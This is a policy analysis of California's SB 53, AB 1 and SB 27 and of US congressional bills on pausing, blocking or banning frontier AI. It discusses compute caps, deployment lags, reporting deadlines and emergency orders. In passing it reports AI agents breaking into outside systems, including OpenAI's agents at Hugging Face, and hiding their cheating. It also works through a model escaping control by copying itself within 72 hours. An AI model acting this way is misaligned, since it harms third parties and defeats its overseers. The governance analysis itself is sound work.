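SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a framework, which they delivered in June 2025. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as narrower than its predecessor and calls it a "light-touch approach". The largest developers must publish their safety plans, report the most serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, and its duties took effect a year later.

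*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a response to a version of the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to regulate early, when its effects are least understood. California's legislature chose to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Under the law, companies design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check the disclosures. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

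According to the Carnegie report, risks that had been hypothetical became documented in the law's first year, as models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The law brought little of this to light. The public learned about most of these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the official page for AB 1, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold, including the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, and a break-in to another company's servers usually causes no physical injury.

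The "verify" part of "trust but verify" is also weak. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two other state laws on AI audits. One creates a voluntary class of government-approved auditors, and the other starts a registry of auditors in 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations within two months on mandatory audits and shutdown powers, and the December bills draw on their report.

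### AB 1 puts evaluators inside the company

AB 1 would rewrite and widen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a close reading of both bills, notes that AB 1 would lower the model threshold from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25, the EU's figure. It would also class recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The strictest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, adds that the bill would cover more companies and more of the development process.

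A developer would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and again before releasing it. The first assessment matters because the EU's duties may not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research. The deadline for reporting an incident would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour when lives are in immediate danger. The definition of an incident would clearly cover break-ins like those of summer 2026.

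The evaluators would work inside the large developers, much as federal examiners work inside the biggest American banks. Because the state would assign them, a company could not pick a friendly firm, whereas it can under the White House accord. California may have trouble finding enough evaluators, since it would be hiring from the same small profession as Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

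AB 1 would also let the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), which mostly deals with fires and earthquakes, issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. Because OES would already have this power when an incident began, it could act within hours. However, AB 1 sets no limit on how fast a developer that passed its assessments could automate its research.

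California senators introduced two other bills the same day. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, and SB 13 seems to build on AB 1. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. SB 27 is stricter than AB 1 but less strict than a moratorium, since it would slow research without stopping it.

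### The two limits in SB 27

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed limits of both kinds to pace AI development. The same forecasters have since examined Becker's bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their praise is not neutral, but they also wrote the most detailed criticism of it so far.

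SB 27 applies its limits to any "very large frontier developer". A developer qualifies if it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, counting both compute and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill's limits would start on April 1, 2027.

The research compute cap sets a ceiling on this fraction:

compute used for frontier AI research ÷ all compute used by the developer.

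The numerator includes training runs, experiments and the AI agents that do research for the company. A developer over the ceiling has to move chips to other work, such as serving customers, or leave them idle. The bill does not yet specify the ceiling percentage.

The deployment lag limits how a developer may use a frontier model for a set period after the model's weights last changed. During that period, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. Suppose the period were 90 days and a company finished a model on June 1. Customers could use it that day, but the company's own researchers would have to rely on older models to automate frontier research until August 30. The length of the period is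 also blank. Anthropic chose 14 days for its voluntary wait, and in August the AI Futures Project suggested about nine months.

A lag slows research more as AI does more of the work. If AI did all the research, a lag would lengthen each generation (the time a model takes to produce its successor) by at most the length of the lag, because work with the older model can continue in the meantime. A three-month lag would stretch a 12-month generation to up to 15 months, a 25% increase, but could make a one-month generation four times as long.

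*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends combining the two policies, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has lasting benefits once research is automated. If only one were politically possible, elifland and romeo would push for that one, though they slightly prefer the cap.

From July 2027, OES could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or require developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety. Becker and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented these powers as what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls "speed limits". Mowshowitz thinks the bill may also allow absolute limits on capability. To inform OES's decisions, developers would publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how they divide their compute, and how much their employees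 think AI speeds up their work.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, by asking a court for an order or a fine. The maximum fine for each violation is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each day. The bill also leaves this percentage blank. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, which a company racing for superintelligence might be willing to pay. At a rate of 1%, a company with $30 billion in annual revenue would face fines of up to $300 million a day, which would add up to a year's revenue in 100 days. The bill has no criminal penalties.

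### What a 15% cap would move

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a frontier developer might divide its compute before and after a slowdown. In the example, 66% of compute counts as capabilities work before the slowdown (64% for research and 2% for customer conversations that the company later trains on), and 20% does afterward. The last column extends the published example to a 15% cap, with the freed compute spread over the other uses in the same proportions.

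| Use of compute | Before | At 20% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 55% |
| Safety research and misuse monitors | 8% | 22% | 23% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Customers and safety work would each get nearly three times as much compute as before. The company would keep all its chips and could earn more from them, so this slowdown would cost it less than switching data centers off.

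Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their proposed 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, the period when automated research rapidly speeds itself up. SB 27 would start three months later, and nobody knows whether its cap will be as low.

A simple calculation gives a delay of about the same size. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

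speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

The cap reduces research compute from 66 units to 15, or 23% of its old level. If research labor stays the same, progress slows to 0.23^0.45, or about 51%, of its old speed. Work that would have taken 12 months then takes a little over 23, so a company that was a year from full automation would reach it about 11 months late. The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model of AI progress, and this equation only shows that a delay of about a year is a reasonable order of magnitude.

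The weakest assumption is that research labor stays the same. AI agents now do part of the research, and they run on the compute that the cap restricts. If all research labor were AI and shrank in proportion to compute, research would fall to 23% of its uncapped speed, and a year's work would take more than four years. But companies would also adapt, for instance by dropping their least useful experiments first.

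A percentage cap also allows more research compute as a company buys chips. A company that doubled its total compute every year would regain its old amount of research compute in a little over two years, even under a 15% cap. It would still progress more slowly than without the cap, but perhaps by a shrinking margin. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete and concludes that it grows in step with compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. The evidence includes a roughly straight-line relation, on logarithmic scales, between training compute and task length in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In this model, a fixed cap would set a company back, but the company would then return to its old pace. OES would have to keep tightening the cap to cause a longer delay.

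Tadepalli's main argument makes the cap look more effective. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. He points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, it also buys them more compute for experiments, and that after accounting for this, AI's share falls below half. If extra research compute explains much of the recent speed-up, then taking compute away should undo much of it.

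### Checking where the compute goes

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips depends on knowing what a company's chips are doing, even if the rule never mentions compute. For example, a company under a deployment lag could use its new model for research on a cluster that no auditor monitors.

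Under the proposed disclosures, a company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, chip type, hours, data and model. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The report would also describe about 30 of the company's supposedly harmless research projects, drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

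In the technical supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not work against a company that wanted to cheat, which could use chips outside the audited set or label capabilities work as something else. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even against such a company. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be at 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the law allowed.

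The sorting in the second step is difficult because one experiment can serve two purposes. A method for making a coding agent follow instructions may make it both safer and a better researcher. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather class a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that is, and they don't care much about activities that use little compute. They note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company could not use its remaining chips for safety.

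In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way to avoid most of these judgments. A law could require, say, 70% of a company's compute to go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions, so if it hid capabilities work in the safety budget, its competitors would get that work too.

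SB 27 requires independent verification of the monthly reports, but not until October 1, 2028, a year and a half after the cap begins. Until then the regulator has no power to audit the reports itself, so the state would mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounting. The attorney general could still bring a case based on a whistleblower's claims, and executives would take some risk by signing false figures. AB 1's evaluators might also see evidence of cheating.

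### Ways around the limits

Smaller models are the most serious loophole. The lag covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that would be available under a lag of several months. They worry that companies could also escape the cap by using only small models for research.

How soon this would happen depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match a 22-month-old model trained with 10^26. If progress has since doubled in speed, as METR estimates for capabilities at Anthropic, the yearly factor is about 12 (3.5²) and the gap closes in 11 months. The danger may therefore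 be less immediate than Lifland and colleagues think, at least when the comparison is with 10^26 FLOP models, but it would grow as methods improve. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

The measure of compute is also easy to manipulate, since the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose half of a company's chips do research with 16-bit numbers and half serve customers with 8-bit numbers, which the same chip can process twice as fast. Research then accounts for only a third of the operations, even though it uses half the chips. A company could thus lower its reported research share without reassigning any chips, and one with many types of chips would have more ways to do so.

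The $1 billion test has a similar weakness. It counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could avoid being classed as a very large frontier developer by shifting money to smaller models.

Research could also move outside the company. The lag applies only to very large frontier developers, so a startup that buys access to a new model may use it for AI research on the day of its release, and that work does not count toward anyone's cap. The model's developer could then license the results or buy the startup. A law could treat research done under contract as the developer's own, but a startup that made a discovery independently and published it would be harder to deal with.

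### Too late for 2027?

April 1 is 115 days after the bill's introduction. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest only on January 4. That leaves less than three months for committees, votes in both chambers and the signature of the new governor, Xavier Becerra. By comparison, SB 53 took more than eight months from introduction to signature.

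California laws ordinarily take effect the following January. Moses notes that a quicker start requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or another route, such as the budget or an executive order. Two-thirds is 54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators. If SB 27 passed in the usual way in September 2027, it would not bind anyone until January 2028.

The forecasts leave little time for that. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is now May 2027, and his colleagues' medians are later that year. If a cap starting on April 1 slowed progress to 51% of its normal speed, it would delay a milestone otherwise due in December by nearly eight months, but one due in May by only about one month. Lifland and colleagues call a delay of a year "quite optimistic" for this bill and worry that the final cap and lag will be too mild.

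They still think the world would be much better off with the bill, because even a year could give people time to negotiate a more lasting slowdown and do safety research. That seems right, though the benefit depends on other people using the year. A delay that produced neither an agreement nor better methods would only postpone the danger.

Political support is broader than it was for SB 1047. The attorney general is co-sponsoring both bills, which he rarely does. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, although he says he would have rejected a similar bill a year earlier because he feared officials would carry it out badly. He also lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of whom speaks for their company, among those who welcomed the bills. A federal law could override the bill.

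### Should the law slow research at all?

Koonin's argument that no jurisdiction can limit AI development alone would apply even more strongly to a single state. The bill's defenders can reply that several leading developers are headquartered in California, and can cite Parrack's case for a moderate slowdown.

Other people accept pacing but mean something much milder by it. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the open letter on pacing. Dean Ball, who also signed, wrote that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*), which means slowing only a future explosion in progress. A 15% cap in April 2027 would probably make progress slower than it is now, so a legislator can't treat all these signatures as support for SB 27.

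Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, supports slowing down but would rather block the internal use of risky models than reallocate compute. This targets the danger more directly, since a model can sabotage research only if researchers use it. But it also depends more on correctly judging which models are risky.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) asks whether a laboratory should take compute for safety research from customers, capabilities research, or both. In his model, taking it from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

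This is a problem for Larsen and Dean, whose example moves compute in the opposite direction. About 70% of the compute taken from research goes to customers. SB 27 would let OES set a minimum share of compute for safety, which would be closer to what Gan recommends and would not require a slowdown.

However, the regulator in Gan's model can delay each capability only until a deadline, which limits how much a slowdown can achieve. The model also assumes that more compute reliably produces useful safety knowledge. If safety research needs time for people to think, or if the purpose of the delay is to negotiate with China, giving researchers more chips is a poor substitute for waiting. Gan's result is therefore a good reason to require a minimum for safety, but a weaker reason to drop the cap.

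Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes AB 1 and supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about limiting the share of compute that companies can use for research. A percentage cap favors larger companies. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for research, while one with 200,000 chips could use only 30,000. Without the cap, the smaller company could use 90% of its chips, or 180,000, for research, which is more than the larger company could use under the cap. A cap on the number of chips used for research would avoid this problem, but it would restrict the companies with the most chips most, and they would oppose it.

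### A speed limit needs a measure of speed

The compute cap limits the computing power used for research, but better algorithms can produce more from the same amount. To limit progress itself, OES needs a numerical measure of a model's capability and a way to track how fast it is rising. In the August debate over the open letter, one commenter quoted by Mowshowitz liked the idea of a speed limit but had "no idea" how to measure it.

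On November 30, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the yardstick.

Perplexity has practical advantages for a regulator. The test is quick, it needs no human graders, and its result is a single number that can register small improvements. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their scores per token are not comparable, but a regulator could fix this by dividing a model's total surprise by the length of the text instead:

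bits per byte = L × N ÷ (B × ln 2),

where L is the average loss per token, N the number of tokens and B the number of bytes in the text. The regulator would also need a text that no company had trained on, and would have to keep it secret.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate on measurement, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could train on text that resembles the test, or hold back a model's score in pretraining and make up for it later. A limit on perplexity would therefore push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure.

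OpenAI's history supports Kaplan on the main point, since a speed limit based on perplexity would have captured hardly any of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Commercial interest also doesn't clearly explain Kaplan's position, because a measure on which a competitor had just reported rapid gains would hurt Anthropic only if its own scores were similar.

Lifland and colleagues had suggested a broader measure in August, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of what finished models can do. They wanted some of the tests to be private so that companies could not train for them. Such an index reflects gains from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but tests become less useful as models solve them, and someone has to decide which new ones to add.

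The choice of measure would have made a large difference in 2026, when OpenAI's perplexity scores began to improve much faster but ECI showed no such break. Only a regulator using perplexity would have had reason to impose a speed limit last spring. SB 27 would let OES limit the rate of progress from July 2027, so OES would have about seven months from the bill's introduction to settle on a measure that developers still dispute.

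## Blocking or banning a model: the bills before the US Congress

No US statute expressly lets an official stop an American company from training or using an AI model. By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would give officials that power, and one that would ban superintelligence outright. Until one of them passes, a president who wants to stop a model must rely on laws that Congress wrote for factories, weapons and foreign enemies.

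### Borrowed powers

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to make developers report on their training, lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and decide where scarce materials go. A president might try to stop a training run by sending the developer's chips elsewhere, but a court could well reject that because the Act is meant to get things made.

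Export controls work faster, and the government used them in June 2026 to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. But they cover only exports, which include sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. They would not apply to a developer that trained a model in Texas and let only American staff use it to build the next one.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions within a day, after declaring an emergency over a threat largely from abroad. It covers dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest, such as a Chinese company's rental of American chips, and is poorly suited to a danger that arises inside an American laboratory. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs, so judges may be reluctant to extend it to training runs.

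The US government's best-known clash with an AI developer began when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the military's use of its model for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Hill's *Schiff stepping into fight over AI guardrails for military* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as Senator Adam Schiff was drafting limits on AI in both areas. In February officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, but instead labeled it a supply chain risk, which keeps a company's products out of military contracts. Anthropic sued on March 9. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on March 26, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while the case continued.

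The label threatened Anthropic's sales but didn't limit which models the company could train. It also gave AI companies a reason to fear any emergency power that one official can use alone.

### Five proposals

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over a model's release, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Seven weeks later they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which included a power to block models. It also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post.

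Stricter bills followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senate negotiators have been working on their own text, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms. Anthropic also circulated a draft on Capitol Hill, and Politico published it in October.

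| Proposal | What triggers a block | Who decides | Time limits and start | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary of commerce | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time; the power starts on enactment | Overrides them on disclosure, audits and incident reports (the revised bill spares stronger ones) |
| MONITOR Act, December | The developer lacks approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No release until approval | Leaves stronger ones alone |
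| SAFE AI Act, draft | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | The secretary of commerce | Emergency halts almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Leaves stronger ones alone |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | The government judges the model unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Negotiators had published no text | Overrides them |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | Evaluators report within 72 hours; then the court sets the pace | Overrides them on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

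The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how an emergency order could work. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

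The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and can skip the usual warning if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can cover training and internal use as well as release, and by default it extends to later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. To continue the block after the provisional order, the secretary must make a full written finding, and then a new one every 90 days. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to 10 years.

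This would be quick enough for many emergencies, but the trigger is narrow. A developer might hand more and more of its research to AI, produce each model sooner than the last, and lose track of what its systems do. If nobody could point to a specific impending incident, the secretary would have no ground for an order. The thresholds are also weak, because officials may raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it, even though better algorithms keep making smaller models more capable.

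The bill would also take some power away from federal officials, including the president, by making these orders the only way any of them could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could still issue an export order on other grounds, but one based largely on such a risk would be unenforceable.

Commerce would also need people who understand the models. Under the bill, licensed private evaluators must alert the secretary to an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the rules for licensing them are not due until 180 days after enactment. Such deadlines often slip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that the incidents it covers still had no settled definition four years later. A LessWrong critique makes a related complaint in its title,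 *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The June draft had offered $100 million a year for the agency in charge, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no budget for the FRONTIER Act.

If reviewers were short of staff, MONITOR would keep unreviewed models off the market. Under OpenAI's June proposal, by contrast, a developer could release its model if federal testers missed their deadline, and the testers could not block the release even if they met it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a testing requirement is only as strong as the testers' capacity. Requiring a license to release a model also does not by itself stop a developer from using an unreleased model for research.

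SAFE addresses automated AI research most directly. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated research. A milder bill from Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track such research without blocking it.

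But most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it on January 3, 2027, the first day of the next Congress, they would start in July 2028. That is later than every date in the AI Futures Project's table for a superhuman AI researcher, except perhaps the one based on staff estimates. Until July 2028, the government would have the power to halt a dangerous model but not to slow the research that leads to one.

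An order to halt also depends on the developer being able to carry it out. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action under the bill, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

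### From 72 hours to a month

Anthropic's draft has much the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, but it requires going through a judge before an order can be issued. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the steps. Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, an evaluator concludes that a model is about to escape its developer's control, and the developer disagrees.

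1. The evaluator has until Thursday, March 4, to tell the Commerce Department.
2. Commerce has to make its own case, separate from the evaluator's. If its staff need a week, they file on March 11.
3. A federal court decides. Anthropic's own suit against the government gives some idea of the time this takes, since the company won its preliminary injunction 17 days after filing. At that speed the court would rule on March 28.

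The process would take 27 days. A judge might issue a temporary order within a day or two, if the final law allowed it, but would still face a technical dispute. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court must decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It must also weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

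An escaping model could outrun even the first step. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes, so 72 hours is enough time for more than 300 copies in a row. A cyberattack can also be over in hours. An order under the FRONTIER Act could come too late as well, because its evaluators have the same 72 hours, but the secretary could act on the day the warning arrived.

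The draft would work better against slower dangers. Someone who uses a model to design a biological weapon still needs weeks or months in a laboratory, and cutting off access after 27 days could deprive them of help they need during that time. The procedure matters only when a developer refuses to act, since any company can switch off its own model without waiting for Commerce.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it running. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI worries that evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. He expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could never set standards for them, so only Congress could fix the problem. Hashim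 does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim explains the draft as Anthropic seeking protection because the executive branch had targeted it. The company's fear is reasonable after the Pentagon dispute. A secretary who disliked a company could use a false alarm to keep its best model off the market for weeks.

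But a court can check officials after they act. Congress could let an order take effect at once and require a judge to review it within, say, seven days. This would be a better compromise than either text, because a developer can recover from losing a week of sales to a false alarm, while nobody can call back 300 copies of a model.

### Can states go further?

Preemption of state law has caused more trouble for these bills than emergency powers have. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws, which the Institute for Law & AI said would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. The June 2026 draft offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic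 Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Opponents quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry".

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would override less state law. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. Its official summary lists California's SB 53 and similar statutes in New York and Illinois as the laws it targets. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

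Even this narrower clause could have disabled California's newer bills. It would have removed most of AB 1, though probably not the state's emergency orders. SB 27's cap on research compute might have survived, because a cap is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But California would probably have lost the monthly reports and independent checks that show whether companies obey it.

Supporters of a single federal rule have a point about cost. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters contrasting uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork". But so far only three states have frameworks for frontier models, and these are similar and affordable for the largest companies to follow.

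Over the autumn, opinion in Congress moved toward letting states keep stronger AI laws. In September a coalition of safety and consumer groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged senators to set a strong federal minimum and let states add to it. SAFE's sponsors adopted the same principle in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act also leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte, who had long wanted preemption, is not formally a sponsor.

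### Defining what to ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, violators would face up to 20 years in prison, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolution. A new cabinet-level department would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek a ban abroad.

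The sponsors' summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill's text sets a higher bar, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, because it requires a system to exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

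The difference in wording could decide whether a model is legal. A model that only equalled people across many fields would meet the summary's definition but might not meet the bill's. Neither definition specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult, a trained professional or the best expert. Both set a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence.

A developer would also struggle to apply the definition before a training run. Suppose officials listed 100 kinds of task and treated 51 as "most", and a company's last model beat people at 44 of them. The company could forecast fairly well how much better its next model would predict text, but not whether it would beat people at seven more tasks. Training after pretraining makes the forecast harder, because it can add abilities that don't show up in pretraining scores. The disempowerment test would be even harder to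 apply, because nobody can run it safely.

This uncertainty is more serious in criminal law because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. If prosecutors had to prove that a developer knew its model had crossed the line, a company would also have a reason not to test its model too closely. An earlier Senate bill avoided these problems by using a similar definition to decide which models officials examine, where imprecision does less damage than in deciding who goes to prison. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a federal program to assess systems that work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains and might modify themselves to escape control.

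The temporary pause in the Sanders-Casar bill has a clearer threshold. It would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a number a developer can estimate before training starts. The pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A careful developer could therefore ask the department before training, although the department would have the same trouble predicting what a training run would produce.

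Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. These characteristics are easier to test for, but some current models already have them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that in the break-in at Hugging Face, which Sanders cited, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating. The ban would therefore cover models like those if "deceive" were read strictly.

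Nobody knows how long the pause would last. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it took over existing agencies, and an AI department would have to hire scarce specialists. Meanwhile, developers could keep improving models just below 10^25 FLOP. SB 27 has the same loophole. A one-year pause would still hold back the largest models, which are the most likely to come near superintelligence.

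Some people who share the bill's aim think it goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that others object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

### No bill has passed

Congress has drafted many bills on frontier AI but enacted none of them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

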